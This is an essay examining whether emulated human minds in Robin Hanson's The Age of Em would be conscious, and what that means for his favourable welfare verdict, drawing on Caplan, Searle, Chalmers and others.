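# Would emulated minds be conscious? An objection to the welfare verdict of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em

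## The book's verdict on em lives and where it assumes consciousness

A whole brain emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to give the same outputs as that brain for the same inputs. Ems are still hypothetical. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who also trained in physics, assumes that ems will arrive within a century or so and become cheap. He spends most of the book using textbook social science to forecast the society they would form. Near the end, he asks whether the em world would be a good one and answers that it would, partly because so many of its inhabitants would find their lives worth living. Critics, above all his colleague Bryan Caplan, reply that this verdict holds only if ems feel anything.

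Here, "feeling" means being phenomenally conscious, so there is something it is like to be the creature, and its pain hurts. A machine might describe its own states fluently without being conscious in this sense. A life is worth living if its welfare is above zero, meaning it is better for the one who lives it than no life.

Whether ems would feel depends on what consciousness is. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever material (or "substrate") carries out that role, so an accurate em would feel what the original felt. Biological naturalists think living brains physically produce consciousness, and that running the right program is not enough to reproduce it. Caplan takes a similar view on Econlib, the economics site where he blogged, writing that thoughts and feelings "require a biological brain". Dualists hold that conscious experience is not itself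 physical. Philosophers also discuss "zombies", imagined beings that are physically identical to people and behave identically but feel nothing. An unfeeling em would be similar, but it would not be physically identical to a person because it would run on chips.

### How ems would live

Making an em takes three technologies, and Hanson thinks any of them could be the last to arrive. A scanner has to record the features and connections of the brain's cells (the first scans would destroy the brain). Cell models have to describe how each kind of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. A computer has to run these models together, fast enough to be useful. Nobody needs to understand how the whole brain thinks. Hanson defines the resulting em, in the book's *Introduction* and first chapter, as having "close to the same overall input-output signal behavior as the original human". An employer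 could talk to it and persuade it to take a job.

Copying software costs little, and most of the economics follows from that. A firm that wants a thousand good programmers can train one and copy her. Once a thousand people have been scanned and engineers have found about a thousand useful tweaks to em minds, Hanson expects competition to push almost all wages to within a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware. Ems then work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day. There are billions of them, possibly trillions, and the typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain. Biological humans can no longer earn wages, so they live on their investments in the em economy, which grows fast enough to make them very rich as a group.

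Em poverty lacks much of what makes poverty miserable today. Most ems work and relax in virtual reality, where they need not suffer hunger, sickness, grime or physical pain. They are also copies of the few people best suited to em jobs, workaholics comparable to Olympic medalists and heads of state, who love their work.

### The verdict and the premise it leaves out

Hanson begins the chapter *Choices* with the standards people seem to use when they judge a distant future. He cites a 2013 study by Bain and colleagues in which people evaluating possible futures for 2050 cared mostly about how warm and moral future people would be, and little about wealth, pleasure or disease. His chapter summary rates the em world well on warmth and morality, and also by "utilitarian criteria of how many creatures find their lives worth living". His reason is that "productive people are happier". At the end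 of the first chapter he writes, "To most ems, it seems good to be an em."

Some readers who dislike the scenario accept this much. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), found it hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world of people who are happy working eighteen hours a day because someone selected them for it. He objected instead that people value more than happiness and material security.

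Hanson's argument that em lives clear the bar is in a blog post, *Rating Ems Vs AI*, on Overcoming Bias. He is answering people who would rather see some other kind of AI take over human jobs, because em lives look worse than their own. In numbered form it goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who objects to the em world on the ground that em lives are poor must either care about something like average quality of life or hold that em lives fall below zero.
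2. Em lives are not much worse than the typical human life in history.
3. The typical human life in history was worth living.
4. So em lives are worth living, and only the complaint about averages survives.

Hanson leaves readers free to reject the third premise, but he expects them to be reluctant, because they would then have to say that most of their ancestors would have been better off unborn. A few philosophers accept this implication. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* discusses David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no more people at all. The argument also has a small logical gap. If the typical human life was only just worth living, a slightly worse life could be worse than no life at all, so the argument needs past lives to have been worth living by some margin.

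The second premise looks reasonable for hunger and disease but less convincing for leisure. At any moment most ems are "spurs", copies that do a few hours' work and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Hanson says most ems remember a good deal of recent leisure, but a thousand spurs can all remember the same holiday, which only one em took. The spur's own existence may consist of a shift at work. If welfare depends on what each em lives through, remembered holidays count for much less than Hanson's description suggests, though a pleasant memory has some value for a worker who enjoys the work anyway.

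None of this addresses the missing premise that ems feel. Premise 2 compares what lives are like for those who live them. Freedom from hunger benefits a worker who would otherwise feel hungry, and a virtual sunset is good for someone who sees it. If ems feel nothing, then on the ordinary way of thinking about welfare, an em has no welfare to compare with a medieval farmer's.

Hanson's evidence cannot show that ems would be conscious either. He has reasons to expect that ems would report liking their lives, since they have comfortable surroundings and descend from people who like hard work. But a good em, by definition, gives the same outputs as the original person, including what that person would say about being happy, so an em that felt nothing would also report being happy.

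### Is the book neutral about consciousness?

Hanson does not claim to have settled whether ems are conscious. Early in the book he lists the questions other people ask about ems ("is it conscious? Is it me?") and says he will instead ask what social world they might live in. But within a few pages he writes that ems "think and feel like humans".

Caplan objected on Econlib in June 2016 that "Robin only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind." His evidence was that Hanson says almost nothing about biological humans during the em era. Hanson even calls ems the reader's "descendants", a word most people would reserve for their biological great-grandchildren. A few days later, again on Econlib, Caplan wrote that a truly agnostic author would have given humans about half the book, and that Hanson gave them more like 2%.

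Hanson replied that these were "complaints about language and emphasis". He said he used the ordinary words for people because he was applying the human sciences to ems, and that repeatedly disclaiming any philosophical meaning would have made the book unreadable. He gave humans less space because little happens to them in the em era, so equal space would have meant a very short book. Caplan reprinted the reply on Econlib with his own answers. He pointed out that humans become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight, which ought to change how many children they have, what they believe and how they compete for status. He argued that finding all that less interesting than the ems makes sense only if ems are literally conscious.

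Page counts are weak evidence, since a historian of the industrial revolution may write mostly about factories without any view on whether farmers matter. The language defense works for most of the book, because a forecast of em wages or em cities depends only on what ems do, and an unfeeling em would bid for hardware just as a feeling one would. The defense fails in the evaluation, where Hanson needs "find their lives worth living" to mean what it means when said of people. That reading assumes ems are conscious, and he gives no argument for the assumption. One of Caplan's readers, Lawrence D'Anna, suggested that Hanson is a materialist who took materialism as his starting point, and asked what was wrong with that. Nothing is wrong with it for a forecast, but it makes the verdict conditional on materialism.

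In a 2016 Econlib post, Caplan then invited ratings from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise) for Earth as it is, for the age of em as Hanson describes it, and for an age of em that ends in human extinction within one objective year. Hanson gave 2, 5 and 4.9.

He added that his own values should not count for or against the book, because he presents himself in it "as an expert on facts, not on values". He also took the question to be about the whole future, not the quality of an average day, with 0 as the worst case and 10 as the best. The 2 therefore stands for humans who carry on without any AI until they die out naturally, and the 5 includes a decent chance that civilization continues beyond the em era.

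Caplan was still appalled. On Econlib (2016) he accused Hanson of treating human extinction as "a minor cost of progress" and said that even an infinite population of ems would not mitigate it. Hanson answered in the comments that a tenth of a point is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge. The arithmetic is fair, but his ranking puts a future that soon has no biological humans far above a long human future without AI. If the ems and whatever follows them feel nothing, it is hard to see what would make that future valuable.

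### Would conscious ems be driven by pain?

Caplan rejects Hanson's verdict whether or not ems are conscious. In Bet On It's *Is It Really Conscious?*, he writes that if ems only simulate feelings, claims about their welfare are "nonsense". His case for thinking so starts from the problem of how anyone knows that other minds exist. If ems are conscious, he expects their lives to be "hard, if not hellish" for economic reasons.

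Hanson argues in the book that employers in advanced industrial jobs almost never use pain, which suggests it does not motivate such workers well. Caplan (2016) thinks the obvious explanation is that free workers would quit, whereas an em has nowhere to go. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit either, and they worked in fear of execution and reached their goal quickly. Slave owners of the past often held back because they did not know how much each slave could do, and impossible quotas led to pointless punishment. Caplan argues that an em's owner could find out by running a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, then hold every other copy to the same standard on pain of torture. He adds that if ems are not conscious, as he believes, this is a great outcome, because humans get rich and the ems suffer no more than "paper in a paper-shredder".

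Hanson replies most fully in *Oarsman Pay Parable*, on Overcoming Bias. A boss who can watch every oarsman can whip the slackers. One who sees only the ship's speed has to punish the whole crew or nobody, and one who sees only the arrival time ends up punishing people for the weather. Noisier measures make any incentive less effective, however brutal it is. Hanson grants that test copies would reveal a worker's general ability, but they would not reveal what she noticed on the job this morning or whether she responded sensibly, which is most of what a boss needs to know in complex work. Resentful skilled workers can also do damage that is hard to trace, and people under threat think less clearly. The history of slavery fits this pattern, since artisans and household slaves got fewer beatings and more pay than field slaves.

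Speed makes supervision harder still. Peter McCluskey, commenting under Caplan's post, calculated that an owner who checks on his ems once a day would see a typical worker about once every three or four years, as the worker experiences time. Em managers could watch more closely, but he expected them to sympathize with their staff as human managers do. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that the first scans kill the person scanned. Either those people expect decent treatment as ems or someone scans them against their will.

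Hanson has the stronger argument about skilled work. Caplan's main example is a crash program to build a bomb, where the state could easily verify success by checking whether the bomb exploded. Most office work has no such simple test. Caplan's prediction that owners would select docile ems is also in tension with his prediction of torture. In *My Caplan Turing Test* (Overcoming Bias, 2016), Hanson quotes him as saying that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners need not spend resources on torturing them. If so, ems would be servile but would suffer little pain.

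But Hanson does not rule out pain. In his review of the research, *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias, he concedes that threats of pain plausibly raised output on American plantations, and that total control would probably be efficient in some em jobs, because "the em world is big, with many corners". Even one percent of a trillion ems would be ten billion, more than the number of humans alive today.

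### Does welfare have to be felt?

The argument so far relies on the assumption that a being without feelings has no welfare. Hedonists accept this because they think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not suffering. On a desire-satisfaction theory, however, a being's life goes well to the extent that the being gets what it wants, and wanting may not require feeling. If a desire is a state that steers behavior toward some outcome, an em has all the desires of the person it was copied from. An unfeeling em that wanted to finish a proof would then be better off for finishing it.

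This would rescue Hanson's verdict without the missing premise, but a desire theorist would have to explain why satisfied desires make an em better off. A chess program pursues checkmate, and few people think it is better off when it wins. The theorist could point to something the em has that the program lacks, perhaps long-term plans or preferences about its own life as a whole. Otherwise, the theorist must add that only conscious beings have desires of the kind that count, which brings the missing premise back. Many human desires are also for feelings, such as the desire to enjoy a meal and not merely process it. An em that felt nothing would inherit those desires and never satisfy them, although its wish to avoid pain would be satisfied automatically. So even on the theory most favorable to Hanson's verdict, unfeeling ems would probably do worse than he supposes.

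Philosophers have not settled the wider question of which beings matter morally. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, report that some think consciousness is necessary for moral status, while others think it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Moral status is not the same as welfare, since a being might have rights without having a good or bad life, but given this disagreement, Caplan's word "nonsense" is too strong. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* cites Kagan (2019) on the moral status of AI that is unconscious but still an agent. Hanson does not appeal to moral status without consciousness. He talks about happiness, and the natural reading of his verdict is that ems enjoy their lives.

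### How sure would one need to be?

A made-up example shows how much the welfare verdict depends on whether ems feel. It assumes that only felt welfare counts, that nobody knows whether ems feel, that welfare adds up across individuals, and that we may weight each outcome by its probability.

One world has 10 billion humans, each with a good life that counts as 1. The other has no humans and 1 trillion ems, each with a life that counts as 0.1 if ems feel and 0 if they don't. The human world scores 10 billion. The em world's expected score is 100 billion multiplied by *p*, the probability that ems feel. The scores are equal when *p* is 0.1, so on these assumptions, anyone who thinks *p* is higher than that should prefer the em world.

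| Worth of one em life, if ems feel | Em total, if ems feel | Probability of feeling at which the worlds tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 billion | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 100 billion | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 billion | 1 |
| −0.1 | −100 billion | none |

This argument, like some others, depends mostly on large numbers. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong consider some 10<sup>19</sup> insects, each with at least a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain. If moral concern is proportional to that capacity, insects outweigh humanity more than a thousand times over. They leave open whether to accept this conclusion or reject the principle. Caplan's remark about infinitely many ems suggests which he would choose.

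The tie matters only when ems replace humans, as in the future Hanson rated at 4.9. In his main scenario, humans survive and grow rich, so ems with lives above zero can only add to total welfare, and any chance that they are conscious counts in that scenario's favor.

The reverse is true if em welfare is negative. If each feeling em's life is worth −0.1, every increase in *p* makes the em world worse, and it would be best if Caplan were right that ems feel nothing. With the 10 billion humans still alive and well, a probability of 0.1 is enough to cancel out all the good in their lives. The total for ems can be negative even if most of them have good lives. If nine ems in ten have lives worth 0.1 and the tenth has a life of torment worth −1, the trillion ems together come to −10 billion. Hanson's verdict therefore holds only if his "corners" make up well below a tenth of the em world.

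Hanson's first premise also allows us to judge outcomes by average welfare, which leads to yet another conclusion. If ten billion humans each have a welfare of 1, the average is 1. Adding a trillion feeling ems at 0.1 each lowers the average to about 0.11, even though no human is worse off. If the ems feel nothing, they have no welfare to include and the average stays at 1. Someone who cares about average welfare should therefore hope that Caplan is right about consciousness, even if every em would otherwise have a life worth living.

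## The reviewers' arguments that ems might feel nothing, and Hanson's replies

Caplan's longest argument that ems would feel nothing appeared on Econlib in August 2016, in the post where he calls claims about the welfare of unfeeling AIs "nonsense". He begins by noting that he knows his own happiness by introspection, even with his eyes closed, but has to infer other people's happiness from their smiles. Philosophers call the task of justifying that inference the problem of other minds.

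Caplan argues that smiles and words are poor evidence of feeling, because so many things express feelings without having any. Nothing written in a diary would convince us that the book itself was conscious. The same goes for films and tape recordings, and for things that respond to what we do, such as thermostats and chess programs. Nobody who raises the difficulty level of a chess game wonders whether the program has started to have emotions. *War and Peace* expresses far more than a mouse does, yet we still think the mouse is the conscious one. Most AI enthusiasts Caplan has met reason that whatever quacks like a duck is a duck, but he objects that "the world is already full of duck calls". He concludes that acting conscious is not enough for consciousness. It isn't necessary either, since a monk who takes vows of silence and expressionlessness remains conscious.

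This argument works against judging minds by behavior alone. But an em produces its output differently from a diary. A diary's sentences about grief exist because someone grieved and wrote them down, and it has no answer to a question its author never considered. An em would work out its own answer, by steps that mirror those in the original's brain. Tom Davies, a reader who commented, argued that ems would be conscious because they "process information exactly as I do".

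The same difference weakens another of Caplan's examples. In Bet On It's *The Incomparable Hanson*, he quotes Hanson's thought experiment about a rock with a message painted on it. According to the message, the rock is a conscious mind that will listen to any argument, and if the words have not changed, neither has its conclusion. Caplan suggests that this should undermine Hanson's views on AI. But nothing happens inside the rock when someone argues with it, which is a good reason to disbelieve the message, whereas an em would process the argument as the original brain would have.

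Another reader, Matt Skene, denied that copying a brain's processing is enough to produce feeling. He cited a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which everyone in China receives radio signals and pushes buttons to pass them on, in the same pattern as the synapses of a brain. Skene sees nothing in this system that looks like a sensation, even though it does all the brain's processing. When a third reader answered that a whole brain emulation must by definition include "the stuff of thought", Skene replied that this holds only if physicalism, the view that everything including the mind is physical, is true by definition. He is right that a definition can't establish that ems feel. His thought experiment is less convincing because, as he mentions himself, nothing in a brain looks like a sensation either.

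Caplan can still call an em an elaborate recording, whose talk of feelings comes from a person who had them. His opponents can say that the em shares with people what produces such talk. It would help to know which similarities to ourselves justify believing that another being feels. Caplan promised an answer at the end of his post, where he said he would soon offer his own solution to the problem of other minds, and that it would strongly suggest AIs are no more conscious than a Choose Your Own Adventure novel. He does not seem to have published it.

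### Caplan's dualism

Caplan came closest to returning to the subject in a later Bet On It post about chatbots, *AI, Muybridge, and the Mind*. He argues that perfect words don't bring software to life any more than perfect pixels bring a portrait to life, because both are "technologies of superficial simulation". Several readers replied that he was confusing a representation with the process that generates it. When a human friend is typing at the other end, the friend is conscious even though the screen isn't. Even if Caplan is right about chatbots, his argument doesn't carry over easily to ems, because developers train a chatbot on what people have written, whereas an em copies a person's brain.

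One of those readers quotes Caplan as saying that "getting the right biological building blocks is crucial" for making an eye. This sounds like biological naturalism, but Caplan takes a dualist position in a 2009 Econlib post. His remark there that thoughts and feelings "require a biological brain" also sounds like biological naturalism, but it describes the lesson he thinks Hanson should draw if Hanson took neurology seriously.

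He had already defended it as a student in 1992, in a term paper for John Searle, probably the best-known biological naturalist. Searle held that the brain causes the mind and that the mind is also a feature of the brain, much as liquidity is a feature of water. In *Solving the Mind-Body Problem*, which he reposted when Searle died, Caplan answers that nothing can be both caused by a thing and identical with one of its features. He concludes that mind and brain are two entities, though the mind cannot exist without the brain, just as an astronaut cannot survive without his spaceship but isn't part of it. He still disagreed with Searle in October 2016, when he posted a critique by the philosopher Michael Huemer on Econlib and called Searle's attempt to avoid both dualism and eliminative materialism "strange".

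Dualism doesn't settle whether ems feel. Caplan suggests it may be a brute fact, with no deeper explanation, that a mind appears whenever there is a working brain, as may be true of gravity. But the brute fact could equally be that a mind appears wherever something processes signals as a brain does. Every observed case fits both versions, because so far only brains have done that processing. Caplan's doubt about ems depends on the narrower version, and he gives no reason to prefer it.

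Caplan's dualism also creates a problem for the em scenario. In Bet On It's *Solving the Mind-Body Problem*, Part 2, he says that the mind "really causes changes in the brain" and that it has free will, so it could at least sometimes have done something else. A computer model containing only cells would leave out the mind's contribution. The em should then behave differently from the person scanned, perhaps so differently that no one would hire it, unless that contribution were so regular that the cell models captured it by accident. In his Econlib review, Caplan does call the age of em "astronomically unlikely", but he doesn't give this as the reason.

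So if someone built an em out of cell models and it talked and worked like the original, Caplan would have to accept either that minds do less than he believes or that the em has acquired one. The em's behavior would not test the view of a dualist who thinks that feelings have no effects.

### The 2009 argument about cryonics

Hanson and Caplan had been arguing about this for years before the book. Hanson has a contract for cryonics, which means freezing people's remains at death in the hope of reviving them later. By Caplan's account, Hanson only wanted his neurons preserved well enough for someone to upload him into a computer. Caplan thought an upload would be a mere simulation, and complained in Bet On It's *What's Really Wrong With Cryonics* that enthusiasts' fascination with technology "crowds out not just philosophy of mind, but common sense". He was mainly disputing whether the upload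 would be Hanson, but he and Hanson were soon arguing about whether it would feel anything.

Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Philosophy Kills*. He says scientists have taken brains apart and found cells that send each other signals, with "no mysterious other stuff". Even if they found something else, he argues, it would only be more stuff sending signals. That we feel just shows that "stuff feels". He adds that the body constantly replaces its atoms without our noticing, because our minds notice changes in signals but not most changes in parts. If new parts sent each other the same signals, he sees no reason to care more about that replacement than about the body's replacement of atoms.

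Caplan answered on Econlib that physics textbooks contain no attempt to connect firing neurons with his feeling pain. He wrote that "you can't see pain through a microscope," so failing to find it there cannot show that pain is physical.

He has a point, because neither a dualist nor someone who thinks pain is a large-scale pattern of cell activity would expect to see pain under a microscope, so the observation favors neither view. A better test is whether brain cells ever do things that their physical inputs don't explain. Caplan's dualism implies that they do, while Hanson's confidence that there is no other stuff assumes that they don't. One commenter, Rolf Andreassen, thought conservation of energy already settled the question in Hanson's favor.

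Hanson had also suggested that better training in hard science would make his view seem less obviously wrong. Caplan proposed a bet on that. Hanson would compile a reading list, and Caplan would report honestly whether reading it had changed his confidence in his own view. If his confidence fell, Caplan would pay Hanson for the time spent compiling the list. If it rose, Hanson would pay Caplan for the time spent reading.

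Caplan said that Hanson would have a 50/50 chance of winning the bet because Caplan was a good Bayesian, someone who updates his beliefs by the rules of probability. This isn't quite right. A Bayesian's expected change of belief must be zero, but the odds of a rise and a fall can be very uneven. Suppose Caplan is 90% sure of dualism. He might expect a nine-in-ten chance that the reading raises this to 95% and a one-in-ten chance that it lowers it to 45%. The average is still 90%, yet Hanson loses nine times out of ten. Caplan's offer to make the stakes proportional to the size of the change makes the bet fair, since nine rises of 5 points balance one fall of 45.

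Hanson commented that he didn't think "this version of the bet will work". A reading list is a weak test of what a whole scientific education would do. Caplan had predicted that Hanson would refuse, because they really disagreed about priors, meaning what each found plausible before looking at any of the science. If so, Caplan added, Hanson should take seriously how ridiculous his position sounds to many people. Caplan's dualism also sounds ridiculous to many people, so the same advice applies to him.

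### Hanson's information argument

Hanson's most careful argument is about what anyone could know. He gave it in 2016, in Overcoming Bias' *Once More, With Feeling*, after reading *The Big Picture* by the physicist Sean Carroll. His target is people who think philosophical zombies make sense. Spelled out, it runs:

1. We get information about a thing only by interacting with it, so that our state becomes correlated with its state.
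2. A zombie has the same brain and the same history as a real person, and acts the same way. If zombies make sense, then feeling has no effect on what anyone does.
3. So if zombies make sense, no part of anyone's brain has ever had information about who feels, including whether that person does.
4. There is no point in holding beliefs about something on which we can never get information.
5. So we should reject the idea of zombies, and with it the idea of feeling as an extra ingredient.

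The third step is strange because, if feeling has no effects, a woman who insists that she feels would be "just as likely to say it if it were not true". She also couldn't know whether she had felt anything yesterday.

Hanson applies the same reasoning to ems. In *Feels Data Is In*, on Overcoming Bias, he disagrees with people who would rather wait and see whether emulations feel. He argues that waiting won't bring better data, because things with the same internal signals would send us the same signals whether or not they felt. In *We Will Never Learn More On Consciousness*, also on Overcoming Bias, he says scientists will eventually trace exactly what makes a person or an em claim to feel, but anyone who has decided in advance that this cannot count as evidence will learn nothing from it. He predicts that "familiar social pressures" would lead most people in a world dominated by ems to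 accept that ems feel, so the popularity of his view there would not be evidence for it.

The blog Nintil replied in 2016 that the brain might cause feeling while feeling causes nothing in return, a position called epiphenomenalism. The two would still be correlated, just as a man's shadow tracks his posture without moving his limbs. But people can find out about shadows only because shadows affect the light that reaches their eyes. Nintil added a correction in 2017, conceding that epiphenomenalism is "troublesome" because it doesn't let consciousness cause anyone's writing about consciousness.

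Another of Nintil's objections still holds after the correction. Someone can believe that feelings cause things in our world and still conceive of zombies in another possible world where feelings are missing. David Chalmers, a philosopher closely associated with zombies, has said that they do not imply epiphenomenalism. If he is right, Hanson's second premise is too strong, and the argument works only against people who think feelings cause nothing in our world.

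Ems raise a bigger problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes on Read the Sequences that a zombie has "every atom and quark in exactly the same position" as the person it duplicates. An em does not, so one can doubt that it feels without believing in zombies. A biological naturalist can agree that anything physically identical to a person would feel as that person does. She thinks feeling is a process in living tissue and that it has effects, including our saying that we feel. Scientists could in principle find that process and check whether an em has it. Caplan also rejects the second premise, since he thinks minds affect brains. One of his complaints about Searle was that Searle's theory gave the mind no causal role.

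Hanson might answer that if an em can say everything its original would say without feeling anything, then the original would have said it without feeling too, so feeling has no effect on what people say. That doesn't follow, because feeling might produce a person's talk of pain while some other process produces the em's. An electric lamp can light a room just as a candle does, without a flame, but the candle's light still comes from its flame, and the room goes dark if you blow it out.

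For his argument to cover ems, Hanson would have to add the functionalist claim that "feeling" refers to whatever does the job, in brains or in chips, and not to the particular thing that does it in brains. His remarks about swapping parts offer this claim some support. If we would never notice a change of material that left the signals alone, then introspection gives us no reason to think the material matters. But since introspection can't detect the material on Hanson's account, it can't show that the material is irrelevant either.

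Hanson comes closest to supplying the missing premise when he endorses Carroll, for whom "consciousness" is "a particular way of talking about the behavior of certain physical systems". Reducing Suffering, a website on ethics and suffering, distinguishes two kinds of physicalist. Type A physicalists see no hard problem in explaining consciousness, and the functionalists among them find zombies inconceivable. Type B physicalists agree that consciousness is physical but think there is a real gap to explain, and some identify consciousness with a particular physical process. Hanson sounds like a Type A physicalist. A Type B physicalist could accept everything he says about brains and still think consciousness occurs only in cells.

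### Are "mind" and "matter" distinct, and do atoms matter?

In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Concept Intuitions*, Hanson gives another explanation for Caplan's confidence. He says Caplan finds it obvious that nothing could be both mind and matter, and concludes from this alone that conscious emulations are impossible. Hanson argues that our concepts evolved because they were useful to our ancestors, which is little reason to expect them to match the basic categories of the universe. People once drew confident conclusions from the difference between "living" and "dead" that now look quaint. He instead proposes "info fundamentalism", the idea that we learn any fact that could have been otherwise, even about ourselves, through causal contact.

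Caplan's 1992 paper is partly open to this charge. He borrows from Huemer the claim that no statement about the mental follows logically from statements about the non-mental. But this is poor evidence that the mental and the non-mental are different things. No statement about the evening star follows logically from statements that mention only the morning star, yet both are Venus.

Caplan also appeals to observation. He says that when he looks inward, he sees of the mind's mass "positively that it has none", which is more than failing to see what the mass is. Hanson again has a good answer, which is that a brain that can't sense its own weight would presumably give the same impression. But this shows at most that a mind could be material. It doesn't show which material things have minds, so a biological naturalist can accept it.

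Hanson's best-known retort does address the choice of material. When Caplan said in June 2016 that no number of ems could make up for human extinction, Hanson commented on Econlib that this made sense only to people who think consciousness and moral value require atoms with "exactly eight protons" in the nucleus. He called it a "bizarrely numerological moral theory". (Eight protons make an oxygen atom. Carbon, the usual example, has six.)

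The joke is unfair to Caplan, since a dualist thinks atoms support a mind but don't make it up. It also misses biological naturalists, who usually care about what living tissue does rather than its atomic numbers. But it is reasonable to ask what brains have that chips lack and why it matters. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) observes that biological naturalists are not always clear on either point. He divides their view into two versions and finds neither entirely compelling. Until someone answers both questions, limiting consciousness to living tissue looks somewhat arbitrary. Hanson also needs to justify his own choice to treat the pattern of signals as the feature that counts.

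### Would competition edit the feeling out?

In his Slate Star Codex review, Scott Alexander worries that even if an em starts as a faithful copy, it could later be altered. Hanson expects engineers to find useful tweaks to em minds, and Alexander thinks competition would push the tweaking much further than the book suggests. An employer could permanently apply the equivalent of a stimulant to selected brain regions, so that workers could not let their minds wander. The employer could also control the switch to a worker's reward center. If ems never think of anything except their task, Alexander is "not even sure what it would mean for the ems to be conscious".

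His reason is that they would not be "doing anything interesting with the consciousness". This reads more like a doubt about the value of such lives than about whether ems would feel. A worker whose employer keeps her reward center switched on might feel wonderful, and a hedonist would have to count that in favor of the em world.

Tom West, commenting on Caplan's review at Econlib, proposed removing ems' self-awareness and keeping their intellect, so that people could stop worrying about how to motivate ems or whether to fear them. He found it almost ridiculous that people could emulate a whole brain and still not know how to suppress its self-awareness. Hanson replied that "we don't know of a 'self-awareness' part of brains you can cut out" while leaving the rest working. West agreed that this was true today, but he expected that anyone able to build ems would understand brains far better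 and have an endless supply of test subjects.

Hanson's reply is convincing for the first ems, because his scenario lets engineers copy a brain without understanding it. It is less convincing for later ems because, as Alexander points out, researchers could run randomized trials on thousands of copies of the same mind and restore any they damaged from a backup. At the typical em's speed, em researchers could do a millennium or more of this work in a calendar year or two. Even then, removing self-awareness might not remove feeling. Most people think a mouse can be in pain, though it probably has little self-awareness.

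Whether employers would want to remove feeling depends on what feeling is useful for. Nintil quotes a 2016 review by Shea and Frith, who found no clear case of a task that requires consciousness. They did see plenty of evidence that consciousness, or a closely related kind of attention, is important for learning, memory and voluntary control. If that holds for whole jobs as well as laboratory tasks, competition would tend to preserve feeling only where it makes work more efficient.

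Functionalism implies that a faithful copy of a tired worker feels tired, because the copy has states that play the same role. That conclusion doesn't extend to a copy edited in this way. If an engineer changed those states so that the worker never slowed down, the change might have removed the worker's tiredness or only stopped it from affecting her work. Her employer would see the same output in both cases.

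## What theories of consciousness imply for an emulated brain

### Simulated rain and simulated sums

The best-known reason to doubt that ems would feel comes from Searle, for whom Caplan wrote his student paper. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and Searle thought a computer simulation of a brain would similarly lack a mind, because computing what a brain would do doesn't give a machine the causal powers by which brains produce minds. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) took it as an empirical fact that certain brain processes are enough for intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things, but argued that running a program is never enough by itself. He later took a similar view of consciousness.

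Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" discusses something close to an em, a program that copies the neuron firings of a Chinese speaker answering questions about a story. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese doing the same job with water pipes, opening and closing valves that stand for synapses. The pipes produce correct Chinese answers, but Searle thinks neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the program copies the pattern of firing but not whatever property of neurons produces understanding.

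Caplan made his own version of this argument on Econlib in the 2009 exchange about cryonics. He wrote that you can't dissect a brain and infer that a simulation of it would be conscious, any more than you can infer that the simulation could "be poured over a fire to extinguish it". One of his readers added the example of a computer that simulates a stomach but digests no food.

But some processes really do happen when they are simulated. In the comments on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that a simulated calculator really adds and multiplies. Another agreed and suspected that consciousness is like thinking and that thinking is computational, but had not seen "a really compelling version" of that argument.

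The dispute is about whether feeling is more like rain, which has to contain water, or like addition, which anything performs if it reliably turns 7 and 5 into 12. Block, the philosopher who devised the China thought experiment, discussed this with Carroll, host of the podcast Mindscape, in January 2026. He said that a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning arguably does reason, but that a machine can carry out the computations involved in freezing without anything freezing. He said of consciousness that "we just don't know."

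Carroll objected that a person inside the simulated storm would say she was getting wet. Ems would live in virtual reality, so this would happen to them all the time. His objection shows that simulated rain can affect an em's signals just as real rain affects a person's. It doesn't answer the original question of whether the em feels the cold, and neither will more examples of storms and calculators.

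### Replacing neurons one at a time

Some of Caplan's readers instead asked him to imagine someone replacing a person's neurons with artificial ones, one by one, and to say when the feeling would stop. Chalmers (1995) gives the standard version of this argument in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks).

Chalmers holds that, under the laws of our world, any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same experiences. This supports Hanson, and it is consistent with Chalmers's defense of the conceivability of zombies because it concerns only what can happen under those laws. A system's functional organization consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on inputs from outside. For a brain, Chalmers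 thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough. On this view, an em with an accurate model of every cell would have the same experiences as the brain it emulates.

He assumes the opposite and tries to show that it leads somewhere absurd:

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of a conscious person feels nothing.
2. Replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Then replace its neighbor, and continue until no neurons remain. The organization never changes, so neither does the behavior.
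3. Experience is vivid at the start and absent at the end, so along the way it must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If it vanishes suddenly, swapping a single neuron back and forth would switch a whole field of experience on and off. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that.
5. If it fades, somebody in the middle of the series is conscious but wrong about almost everything he feels.
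6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the silicon duplicate probably feels what the person felt.

Chalmers calls the person in the intermediate case Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe sees a tepid pink where the original person saw bright red, and feels the mildest twinge where the original had a throbbing headache. He still raves about the bright uniforms and complains about his head. Although he is attentive and rational, he can never find out how little he is feeling. If Joe is possible, we could be wrong about the strength of an em's feelings, as well as their existence, if we relied on its reports, and an em that raved about its job might enjoy it only faintly.

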